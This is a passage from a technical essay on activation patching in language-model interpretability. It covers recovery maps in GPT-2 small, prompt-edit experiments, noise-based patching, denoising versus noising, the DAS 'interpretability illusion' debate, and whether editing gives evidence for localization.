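The rows with a 1 in every column are the cuts. The first two networks give the same output for every input, but patching either the middle or the last position after layer 1 gives different results in the two networks. Premise 2 is therefore false for those patches, even though one of them replaces the residual stream at the changed token's position.

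The scores of −0.4 and 1.4 arise because the two layers of the third network push the output in opposite directions. Real models also produce scores outside the range from 0 to 1, and those in the map for the Einstein prompts range from about −0.25 to 1.11. In the toy network, the scores for the middle and last positions after layer 1 always add up to 1, but only because the network just adds and multiplies by constants. In a real transformer, the sum can be more than 1 if either position is enough by itself, or less than 1 if both are necessary.

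### Reading a recovery map

The *Exploratory Analysis Demo* in the software library TransformerLens works through the running example with GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and eight prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". Each corrupted prompt changes the giver to the other person, so in this example Mary gives the bag. The average logit difference is +3.55 on the clean prompts and −3.55 on the corrupted ones. The notebook copies the clean residual stream into the corrupted run at the start of each layer, one position at a time. Each prompt has 15 tokens, including a start-of-text marker, so the resulting map has 12 × 15 = 180 cells.

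The architecture and the choice of prompts determine 125 of those 180 cells. Ten tokens precede the second name, and since attention runs only backwards, their activations are identical in both runs at every layer. That fixes 120 cells at 0. In the bottom row, where the patch replaces embeddings, the second name must score 1 and the four tokens after it must score 0. The weights can affect only the other 55 cells, which cover the second name and the four tokens after it in the eleven rows above.

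The value at the final token in the top row is not guaranteed, because that row shows the stream at the start of the last layer, whose attention heads could still copy in the second name from an earlier token. An additional row taken after the last layer would be fixed throughout, with 1 at the final token and 0 everywhere else.

Because both ends are fixed, the position where patching recovers the answer must shift from the second name to the final token somewhere in the layers between. "The information moves from the second name to the final token" is therefore true of any transformer that gives different answers to these two prompts. *Attribution Patching* makes the same point about this example and calls the two ends "not very surprising". The TransformerLens notebook predicts that the final position will matter in later layers and not in early ones, and reports that the results agree,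 but this prediction was unlikely to fail.

The model's weights determine when the information moves and by what route. In GPT-2 small, recovery stays at the second name until layers 7 and 8, then shifts to the final token within those two layers. Patching the words in between ("gave the bag") never recovers much. The model could have given the same answers by moving the information in layer 1, moving it gradually over ten layers, or holding it at "gave" for a while. In other cases, information does seem to stop at an intermediate token. The Einstein prompts ask Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, who in a list shares Einstein's profession. The middle layers show recovery at "Newton" and at the comma after it, and by layer 34 the last position has the strongest effect.

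The depth of the crossover is hard to predict. Before running their experiments on Laya, Khan and colleagues wrote down that they expected the model to read the option names in the first third of the network, but the experiments pointed to the middle. Blocking attention from each marker to the name beside it in layers 14 to 17 reduced how often a fine-tuned version of the model followed misplaced names from 67% to 16%. Nine of the twelve predictions they could score were wrong, which would be very unlikely if the outcomes had been guaranteed.

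A crossover also narrows the search for particular components. In GPT-2 small, it suggests looking in layers 7 and 8 for heads that read from the second name and write to the final token. When the TransformerLens notebook patches each head's output separately, three of the heads that matter are in those layers. The notebook then patches only the value vectors, which carry what a head copies, or only the attention pattern, which determines which positions the head reads from. The value vectors matter for these three heads, while the attention pattern matters for important heads in earlier and later layers. None of these patches is a cut, so each result depended on the weights.

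However, the map does not show what the model moves in layers 7 and 8. By then, the model may have computed at the second name's position that this name has occurred before, and heads may pass on that fact. Or heads may pass on the name itself, and the model may compare it with the earlier names at the final position. *Attribution Patching* describes both possibilities and notes that the map tracks the information about which name came second, not the computation the model performs on it. Both mechanisms predict the same crossover, so the crossover has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between them, although it is strong evidence against the hypothesis that the model moves the name in layer 1.

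### Guaranteed patches as code checks

Patches with guaranteed results can still test the patching code. The simplest check is to patch a run with its own activations, which should change nothing. Khan and colleagues did this and measured a difference of 0.0. But code that never applies the patch will also pass this check. Copying in the clean embedding of the changed token catches that error, because recovery will be 0 instead of 1.

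Copying the whole residual stream at one layer should also give 1, but this check can miss layer errors. If the code reads from and writes to layer 6 when the researcher asked for layer 5, the result is still 1, because every path from input to output passes through the stream at either layer. Patching single positions can expose the error. Patching the final token must give 0 at the embeddings and 1 after the last attention layer, and code that is off by a layer will usually get one of these values wrong. Patching positions before the changed token should give 0 at every layer, so a nonzero score there may mean that the code is patching the wrong position.

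These mistakes can be hard to see. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) points out that a Mamba block returns its own output and the residual stream separately, and that the returned stream does not yet include that output. Anyone who saves the stream as the state after the block is one block behind. The saved vector differs from the true one by about 31% of its length in the middle of the network and by more than 90% at either end. In GPT-NeoX, a family of transformers, the last entry in the standard list of hidden states has already gone through a final normalisation step that the others have not. Neither mistake produces an error message. A researcher who reads one version of the state and writes it in place of the other has not copied the clean activation, so the proof no longer applies and recovery at the last block will generally differ from 1.

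### A high score that was not noise

A 2026 write-up of a patching study reports a result that resembles a guaranteed one. The prompt names four fruits and then lists three of them, and the model, Qwen1.5-1.8B, should supply the fourth. The clean prompt lists Peach, Orange and Grape, so the answer is Mango. The corrupted prompt replaces Orange with Mango, so the answer is Orange. Copying the first MLP's clean output into the corrupted run gives a recovery of about 99.5%.

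The write-up suggests that the 99.5% recovery is noise, misleadingly high because the first MLP's output is nearly the same for both prompts and the patch barely changes the logit difference. But under the recovery formula, a patch that changes nothing scores 0. A score of 99.5% means the patch moved the logit difference from −10.72, its value on the corrupted prompt, to about +9.25, close to the clean prompt's +9.35, so the model went from strongly favoring Orange to strongly favoring Mango.

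The explanation depends on which positions the patch covered, but the write-up gives only the layer. Copying the entire residual stream at the final position restored almost nothing before layer 12, so patching the first MLP's output at only that position could hardly have restored nearly everything. Unless the code has a bug, the patch must have included the position of the changed fruit, where the first MLP receives a different word in the two runs.

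The TransformerLens notebook found something similar in GPT-2 small, where the only MLP with much effect on the choice of name was the first, at the position of the second name. The notebook's tentative explanation is that the first MLP acts as an extension of the embedding, and that later layers get the word's identity mostly from that MLP's output. If Qwen works the same way, the patch is close to replacing the input word with the clean one. The patch is still not a cut, because the original embedding continues past the MLP and the first attention layer has already used it. The 99.5% is therefore some evidence about how this model represents words, but very little about how it works out which fruit is missing.

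The write-up proposes copying in the first MLP's output from an unrelated prompt to check whether recovery is similar. If the output extends the embedding, a donor prompt with some other word at that position should score nearer 0.5, because neither Orange nor Mango would then be crossed off the list and the model should not strongly favor either. A donor with "Orange" at that position should restore almost the full score, even if the rest of its text is unrelated to fruit.

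## What changing an input token does show

Premise 3 is that the researcher already knew the answer depends on the changed token. This is usually true in a patching study. But people often start from a puzzling answer without knowing which part of the prompt caused it, and they have to change the prompt to find out.

### Finding the words that matter

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of search at Anthropic. Their pipeline, CHIVE, uses AI models to look for unexpected behaviour in another model's answers, and then to edit the prompts to look for a cause. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

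One prompt asks Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, to explain an animation script. The script's function randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. The call randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gives the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the pipeline renamed the parameters to a and b and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers. Names that suggest a range, such as upper and lower, also triggered the error, while multiplier and offset did not.

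Each investigation has four steps.

1. The model under study answers a prompt 30 times.
2. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and rates how unexpected they are. If a behaviour is odd enough and occurs at least 30% of the time, this model writes a yes/no question that defines it.
3. An investigating agent edits the prompt to test possible causes, usually in 10 to 15 experiments. After each edit the model under study answers 30 more times, and a separate model applies the same yes/no question to every answer.
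4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

Because the yes/no question stays fixed, the agent can't redefine the behaviour after seeing which edits had an effect.

Karvonen and colleagues use the measured effects of the edits as ground truth rather than the written explanations, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. From each investigation they took up to four claims that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the rate moved by 50 points or more and false if it moved by 15 or less, and dropped the cases in between. After they removed claims with vague causes, effects that didn't reproduce, or edits that changed several things at once, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained, roughly half of them true.

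They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversations and asked it how probable each claim was. It misjudged about a quarter of them. Its AUROC, the chance that a random true claim gets a higher estimate than a random false one, was 0.814, and guessing would score 0.5. So a strong model that had the whole conversation often couldn't predict whether an edit would matter. The error rate for ordinary prompts is probably lower, because CHIVE selects for unexpected behaviour and its false claims are hypotheses that the agent found promising enough to test. Still, researchers clearly don't always know the result of an edit in advance.

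In another case, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". The prompt contained "xqc" as a default setting for an unrelated tool, and changing that default eliminated the behaviour. Without this test, Gemma might have seemed to be recalling a well-known example, since "xqc" is the name of a famous streamer.

Such results can look obvious afterwards because the right explanation was already among the ones people had considered. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which an interpretability tool had suggested why a model did something odd, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour. In every case, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. But listing possible causes doesn't establish which one is right, and the prompt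 edits help to do that.

### Predicting behaviour without a mechanism

Karvonen and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do under new edits, a standard called counterfactual simulatability. They used it to test three tools that turn a model's activations into verbal descriptions. Opus 4.8 could consult one of these tools up to five times before judging each claim, but none of them improved its AUROC, which was 0.814 without the tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but those from one tool, the natural-language autoencoder, described the feature as the cause of the behaviour for only 3 of 479 true claims. In a blog post on the work, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive, and that researchers should ideally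 check them by changing the prompt or the activations.

The edits are good evidence about behaviour. Renaming two parameters changes little else, and chance can't plausibly explain a fall from 26 errors in 30 to 1. But the edits don't show how the names lead to the error. Gemma might recognise a familiar type of function from its parameter names and recall the usual range without doing any arithmetic. Or it might compute the correct range and then override it in a later layer. Both mechanisms predict errors with max and min and few with a and b, so the likelihood ratio between them is about 1. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a testable claim about behaviour, "not an explanation of the model's internal computation".

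Another of their experiments shows that accurate predictions don't require access to a model's internals. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how prompt edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other about as well as the other predicted itself.

They also barred the predictors from using activation patching, because patching would approximate the prompt edit whose result the predictors were supposed to foresee. That reason partly supports the critics. If the question is only whether an answer depends on a word, patching is an indirect way of editing the prompt. Patching is more useful for questions about what happens between the prompt and the answer.

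### The second prompt sets the question

Even for those questions, a patch can reveal only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in". If the other prompt is the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", patching can locate where the model represents the language. If it is "The Louvre is in", patching can locate where the model handles the landmark. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" can locate what determines which fact the model recalls. These experiments all concern the Colosseum, but they could identify entirely different parts of the network.

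The choice of second prompt is subtler in the running example, where the clean prompt has the form "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The table lists four options. Three are from Heimersheim and Nanda, and the fourth, which only reverses the first two names, is added here.

| Names in the second prompt | Correct answer | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | John | Which name is the answer, and where it stands |
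| Mary and John … Mary | John | Which name is the answer, but not where it stands |
| Mary and John … John | Mary | Where the answer stands, but not which name it is |
| John and Mary … Alice | None | Whether any name occurs twice |

Suppose a head signals only that the answer is the second name in the sentence. It should behave the same way in the clean run and in the run on "Mary and John … Mary", so patching between them would not detect this signal. Swapping only the first two names in the clean prompt would change the signal but leave "Mary" as the correct answer. The denominator of the usual recovery score would then be near 0, so the researcher would need another measure.

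Zhang and Nanda found effects of this kind in GPT-2 small in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). Earlier work had identified three "name mover" heads, which attend to the indirect object and copy it into the answer. When Zhang and Nanda changed the repeated name in the second clause, they detected at most one of these heads by patching. When they changed the two names in the first clause, they detected all three with almost all of the methods they tried.

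The sentence template matters as well. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different templates for the same task activate distinct circuits. It also cites an earlier finding that a fast approximation to patching selects significantly different circuits when researchers draw new prompts from the same distribution. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found instability in GPT-2 small even with exact interventions. It acknowledges that a stable core might remain while less important connections vary.

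### Noise instead of a second word

Some researchers don't use a second prompt. To study how GPT models recall facts, Meng and colleagues (2022) added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", and then restored clean activations. The strongest effects were in the early-middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject.

Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise to the subject with swapping it for a similar subject. They tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts, patching five neighbouring MLPs at a time. With noise, the patching effect had a clear peak around layer 16, but with swapped subjects the peak was much less noticeable. When they varied the number of MLPs patched together, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

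Noise and replacement also detected different sets of attention heads in the running example. With probability as the measure, each detected 6 of the 13 heads that Zhang and Nanda were looking for in GPT-2 small.

A likely reason is that noise does more than remove the name. On clean prompts, the name mover heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object. Replacing the repeated name kept this pattern but swapped the two names' roles. Noise split the attention almost evenly between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored the values of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Recovery was 1.04 with replacement but only 0.49 with noise, probably because noise had damaged other inputs to the name movers.

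Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, replacing tokens gave a sharper peak than adding noise. They recommend replacement where possible because the model then processes an ordinary sentence, whereas noise produces vectors unlike any that occurred in training.

Researchers have since used noise less often, partly because its effect depends heavily on how much is added. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still produce the right answer. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of models that produce mathematical formulas, avoids noise for the reason Zhang and Nanda give. But some papers still use it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), for instance, follows the original procedure.

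*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) repeated its main measurements with a neutral word in place of noise, and its structural conclusions held. The noise had made the model produce repeated characters, code fragments and other degenerate text in 6 of 10 test cases, which can inflate recovery scores. Suppose the clean logit difference is +4 and a patch brings the corrupted run to +1. If the corrupted run started at −2, recovery is 3/6, or 0.5. If noise pushed the starting point down to −8 and the patch still reached +1, recovery is 9/12, or 0.75. So results obtained with noise aren't necessarily wrong, but the size of a recovery score may partly reflect how badly the noise disrupted the model.

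### What each direction of patching measures

A researcher who has chosen two prompts must still decide which run to patch. Suppose two heads, A and B, carry all the information about the changed word to the output. Each head can hold its clean or its corrupted value, so there are four combinations. The table gives the output for three ways the model might combine the two heads' values, scaled so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1.

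| Values of the heads | Both needed (AND) | Either enough (OR) | Each adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A clean | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only B clean | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Running the two prompts gives only the top and bottom rows, which are the same for all three networks. The middle rows require a patch because each prompt sets both heads at once.

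If f(a, b) is the output, with 1 for a clean head and 0 for a corrupted one, denoising and noising A have these effects:

denoising effect of A = f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)

noising effect of A = f(1, 1) − f(0, 1)

Denoising measures what head A contributes while head B is corrupted, and noising measures what A contributes while B is clean. The denoising and noising effects are 0 and 1 in the AND network, 1 and 0 in the OR network, and 0.5 each in the additive one. Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect shows how the heads interact. The difference is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 if their contributions add up. A researcher who patches in only one direction can't calculate it.

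Real networks can contain partial OR arrangements. When researchers disable one of GPT-2 small's name mover heads, backup heads partly compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research in which this kind of backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, disabling a head that normally adds 3 to the right answer's logit would lower that logit by only 0.9. The head would look much less important than it is, although its effect would usually still be visible.

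### Tracing a misleading name through the layers

In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) first changed words to see how much those words affected the answer, then patched activations to find where the model kept the information. They used 45 short Python functions, each in three versions. In the original, the code did what its names and comments suggested. One variant changed a name or comment, for example from "even" to "odd", and the other changed the code so that it no longer matched the name or comment.

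Four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had to predict the code's output. Conflicts between the code and its names or comments lowered accuracy by 39.7 percentage points on average, and many of the wrong answers matched the misleading name or comment. Llama 3.1 lost only 20 points when a name or comment was wrong but 40 when the code had changed, a difference that would be hard to guess in advance. The averages don't estimate how often such errors occur in practice, because the researchers kept only pairs on which at least one of the models had made the intended mistake.

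They then patched the residual stream at each layer and position from the changed word onwards. At the changed word, the best recovery had a median of 1.01, typically around layer 2. At the final position, the median was 1.00, typically around layers 23 to 26. These scores are close to what the cut argument implies for any network, so they are little evidence about these models in particular.

The results from the tokens in between are more informative. A few of these, which the researchers call carrier tokens, had a substantial effect in layers 10 and 11. In one example, changing "even" to "odd" affected the residual stream at the "0" in the code's test for even numbers. The model had evidently combined information from the misleading word with its representation of the code. Half of the patching runs had no more than one carrier token, so most of the text after the changed word had little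 effect on its own.

The median recovery for carrier tokens was 0.52, but the study counted only sites that scored at least 0.3, which raises the median. Cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.5 gave a similar overall pattern, and so did patching in the opposite direction. When the models wrote tests for the functions instead of predicting their output, carrier tokens also appeared in those tests, at around layers 11 to 13. Abdelsalam and colleagues didn't identify the heads that moved the information or the operations performed on it. They present their map as a guide to where to start looking for those heads.

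### An answer that neither prompt gives

In the earlier arithmetic example, a successful patch would give an answer different from both prompts' answers. *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2025) found such answers in tasks where a model has to retrieve information from a text. Suppose one prompt tells a story set in Valencia and asks for the city, while another tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character. The correct answers are "Valencia" and "Bob". Variengien and Winsor ran prompts like the one about Bob and replaced the residual stream at the final position with the one from a prompt like the one about Valencia.

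In Pythia-2.8b, the result depended on the layer. Patching before layer 13 changed nothing, so the answer in this example would still be "Bob". Patching after layer 27 mostly gave the other prompt's answer, "Valencia". But patching at layers 15 and 16 made the model answer one prompt's question using the other prompt's story, which here gives "Paris". It did this as accurately as it normally answers questions. Variengien and Winsor call this effect request-patching.

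Variengien and Winsor tested 18 models, from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 sets of tasks that included answering questions, translating and tracking variables. They kept the 106 combinations of model and task on which the model was more than 70% accurate without patching. In 98 of these, the mixed answer reached at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives to a correct answer. The effect also occurred when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the copied vector doesn't depend on one fixed arrangement of the text. The effect seems to be absent in large models on a task of continuing an abstract pattern, which they suspect is related to the models' size and the task's simplicity.

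Neither input leads to "Paris", so the objection that a patch only re-creates the input does not apply to this result. The patch could fairly be described as re-creating a third prompt, the story about Bob followed by the question about the city, but nothing in the set-up guaranteed that outcome. The original question was still in the text and later attention heads could still read from it, so the final position at layer 15 is not a cut.

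A model could also give the same answers to every ordinary prompt and still fail this test. If the question follows the story, the model could look up the answer while processing the question, then pass only the finished answer to the final position. Patching that position could then give "Bob" or "Valencia", but the patch would contain no request for later layers to apply to the new story. Request-patching is strong evidence against this mechanism and favours one in which the final position first receives a representation of what to look for and later layers find it in the text.

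Variengien and Winsor also used the effect to counteract distracting text. They added text that led models to give irrelevant answers, then patched in the request from a single prompt that a person had checked. Accuracy rose from 15.5% to 97.5% in Pythia-12b, and from 0% to 70.5% in the much smaller Pythia-410m.

The patch does not show which components look up the answer. In their closer study of Pythia-2.8b, the heads that contributed directly to the answer varied with superficial details of the prompt. Some responded to a question about the city only if the city had a particular name, such as Cusco. The division into making a request and looking up the answer held across many prompts, but the components that did the looking up changed.

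## Why a successful edit inside the network may not locate a mechanism

A patch can produce an answer that neither prompt gives and still point to the wrong part of the network. For example, the prompts "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to" both call for "Mary" and differ only in whether Mary is the first or second name. If a patch carries the signal "the answer is the first name" from the first prompt into the second, the model should answer "John", which is wrong for both.

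Makelov, Lange and Nanda found a patch that pushes GPT-2 small towards this answer from a layer that seems to play almost no part in the task. They call this an "interpretability illusion" in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

### Patching a single direction

Many researchers expect a model to store a concept as a direction in the space of activations, with many concepts sharing one vector. To test a single direction, they use subspace patching, which changes only the part of an activation that lies along it. If v is a vector of length 1 and p is an activation's dot product with v, the patched activation is:

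patched = original + (p of donor − p of original) × v

Everything at right angles to v stays as it was.

Researchers seldom know the direction v in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds it by training a direction until patching along it has the predicted effect on the model's answers. The training uses only those answers, so it doesn't constrain how patching produces the effect.

Suppose two ordinary prompts each produce an activation consisting of two numbers, x and y. The first number is +1 for one prompt and −1 for the other, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second affects the output but is 0 on every ordinary prompt. The two activations are therefore (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Makelov and colleagues call the x direction disconnected and the y direction dormant.

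Copying x alone does nothing because the network ignores it, and copying y alone does nothing because it is 0 in both runs. Copying the whole activation does nothing either. Now patch from (−1, 0) into (1, 0) along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The two dot products are −1/√2 and 1/√2, so their difference is −√2:

patched = (1, 0) − √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1)

The patch turns a difference in x into a y value of −1, which no ordinary prompt produces, and the output changes. Swapping the donor and recipient prompts gives (0, 1). The output therefore follows the donor prompt, as it would if the network used this activation to carry the information. The effect is largest when the patched direction mixes x and y equally. For a direction at an angle α to the x axis, the change in y is the difference in x times cos α × sin α, which peaks at 45 degrees.

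### A direction in an unimportant layer

This can easily happen in MLPs. In GPT-2 small, each MLP expands the 768 numbers of the residual stream into 3,072 hidden activations, and an output matrix maps these to 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space therefore have no effect on the MLP's output. The output matrix can also write along essentially any direction of the residual stream, including directions that the MLP doesn't write along during the task in question.

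The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 signal where the repeated name appears, and the name mover heads in later layers use that signal. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads, but the original study of the circuit found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction on this MLP's hidden activations at the last token and another on the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both directions on names, objects, places and a sentence template they had not used in training.

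The usual recovery score doesn't suit two prompts with the same correct answer, so the score used here is the percentage of the original logit difference that the patch removed. At 100% the two names have equal logits, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit.

| What the patch copies | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
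| Trained direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

For the residual stream, "disconnected" means the part that cannot affect where the three main name mover heads look.

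The MLP results resemble the two-number example. Copying every hidden activation makes the model slightly more confident in the right name, yet copying one direction cuts the logit difference by almost half, from roughly 3.5 to 1.9, which lowers the odds from 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Removing the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores eliminates most of this effect. In the residual stream, by contrast, the trained direction keeps most of its effect.

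As a further control, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on the hidden activations of an MLP with random weights. They patched along this direction and added the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output. This removed even more of the logit difference than patching along the direction trained in the real MLP.

The successful patch is therefore almost no evidence that the MLP has learned to carry the position signal. Training can find an effective direction whether the MLP has learned this or has learned nothing, so the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is close to 1. But the success isn't guaranteed in the sense of the cut argument. It requires the position signal to be present in the residual stream at that point and later heads to respond to it, so it is some evidence for both.

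### Changing a fact where the model may not store it

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern with facts in GPT-2 XL. For a pair of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", they trained a direction in an MLP so that patching along it from the second prompt into the first would change "Paris" to "Rome". The patches often worked, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction. Patching the entire MLP activation barely changed the logits of the two cities.

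This may explain why permanent edits to a fact can succeed even in layers that don't appear to store it. Hase and colleagues found this with ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues that makes a small change to one MLP's output matrix so that the model gives a new answer. Makelov and colleagues showed that an intervention along one direction closely imitates a ROME edit in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, every intervention scored below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model became certain of the new answer. A ROME edit can thus work by opening an unused route through the layer, so its success doesn't show that the model stored the fact there.

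### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the developers of DAS, answered the criticism in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as discoveries about how networks represent information.

Wu and colleagues argue that the test for an illusion also rejects correct explanations. Their example is a tiny network from the original paper, with hidden activations (x, 0, x) and an output of twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. The third number carries the signal. If x is 1 and the donor's x is 5, patching the third number changes the output from 1 to 5. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch with the remainder alone, the output rises only to 1.8,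 which is 20% of the original effect.

That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length of about 0.45, whereas a patch along a direction uses a vector of length 1. Under the patching formula, rescaling the remainder to length 1 restores the full effect, although Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger. The rescaled vector is (0, 2, 1)/√5 and the dot products differ by 4/√5, so the patched activation is (1, 0, 1) + 0.8 × (0, 2, 1) = (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5.

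This doesn't make the test useful in the tiny network, because the misleading direction also passes. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 5, and its remainder also points along (0, 2, 1). The output depends on only one direction, so every remainder must point along it. In GPT-2, the output matrix lets up to 768 dimensions affect the output, and the test did separate the MLP from the residual stream.

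Wu and colleagues' broader argument doesn't depend on this arithmetic. Activations vary between prompts in ways that later layers partly ignore, and a good description of a representation may include some of that variation, so a direction isn't spurious just because it has a disconnected part.

They also read the indirect object results differently. The model solves the task 91.6% of the time, so they regard a patch that flips only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch can halve a logit difference while barely changing the output, for example by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is possible, but the logit difference in GPT-2 was already large before the patch. Makelov and colleagues answer that circuits often spread a signal over several components, and that three components with an effect of this size would flip the answer.

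When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they flipped 70% of answers by intervening on the residual stream after layer 8, and 4% by intervening on the MLP. They concluded that the MLP holds hardly any information about name position. The two groups therefore agree about the MLP but disagree about whether DAS gave a false positive, which depends on whether 4.2% or 46.7% is the number to report.

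Wu and colleagues' reply is more persuasive on facts. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to make the model return the donor's answer, which is "radically unsurprising", and that it would probably fail on other facts. They would train on many examples and test on new ones. Their objection weakens the experiment as a criticism of careful uses of DAS, but it also confirms that changing one answer is poor evidence of where a fact is stored.

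Both groups expect such directions to be common in MLPs, but they disagree about how to interpret them. Makelov and colleagues concede that there is no settled definition of the true mechanism. The MLP might contain two real position signals that normally cancel, and the patch might separate them. In the tiny network, rotating the axes even makes the misleading direction look like the one that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation unlikely in real models because it would have to occur in nearly every MLP between the heads that write a signal and the heads that use it.

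The random-weights control supports Makelov and colleagues on claims about what the network does on ordinary prompts, but Wu and colleagues are right that the patch establishes the weaker claim that changing the activation in this way would change the answer. Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, where no signal from an earlier component can bypass the patch at that position, and then checking which components write to each direction and which respond to it.

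### The best edit at randomly chosen heads

DAS optimises an edit at a location the researcher has already chosen. Its success would be stronger evidence that the mechanism is there if equally good edits were hard to find elsewhere. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people may answer wrongly because of misconceptions.

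They began with an existing method, inference-time intervention:

1. For each head, train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell true answers from false ones using the head's output. Select the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.
2. At each selected head, add a vector that points from the average activation on false answers to the average on true answers.
3. Let the model answer questions, and have other models rate the answers for truthfulness and informativeness. The score is the product of the two averages, so evasive answers do badly.

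Wang and Veitch compared the selected heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads. The selected heads scored much higher (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and edits at random heads often had no noticeable effect. Many readers would take this as strong evidence that the selected heads hold something specific to truthfulness.

The comparison is flawed because the same activations determined both which heads to edit and how to edit them. Where a probe is inaccurate, the difference between the average activations may be mostly noise, so the random heads might have failed because they received worse edits.

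To remove this handicap, Wang and Veitch directly trained the vectors added at the chosen heads to make true answers more probable relative to false ones. As an upper limit, they trained edits at all heads at once in the same way, which made the answers almost perfectly truthful and informative. Edits at the 16 selected heads came close to that limit, and so did edits at many of the random sets of heads from the earlier comparison.

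They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them worked as well as training all the heads, and none of the five had an accurate probe. But these edits are less local than they sound, because each adds a vector at a single head with a strength that can depend on the outputs of every head in that layer.

Suppose an edit at a head that holds truthfulness would always succeed, while an edit at any other head succeeds 5 times in 24. A success at one head then has a likelihood ratio of about 4.8. If the 24 heads are typical, a random set of 16 has a probability of 1 − (19/24)¹⁶, or about 98%, of containing at least one head where the edit works on its own, and the ratio for a success with 16 heads falls to about 1.02. That success is little evidence that the mechanism is in those heads, because it would be almost as likely if the behaviour were not specific to them. This problem is separate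 from the worry that steering merely makes a model say a particular word, since the ratings covered whole answers.

The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers, not by answers it writes itself. The experiment therefore doesn't show that truthfulness is spread evenly over the model. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may matter more for what the model "knows" than for what it writes, but caution that their results are not rigorous evidence for this.

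The study covered only one behaviour in one model. A trained edit also has more freedom than an ordinary patch, which can only copy values from a real run, so ordinary patches at random heads may succeed less often than trained edits do. A researcher can check this by running the same patch at random locations, which is one kind of null baseline.

### When one component's effect depends on the others

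A patch can also give a misleading score even when it changes a component that does take part in the task. Denoising and noising, for example, gave different results in the AND and OR networks discussed earlier. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result for any single attention head or MLP in a transformer.

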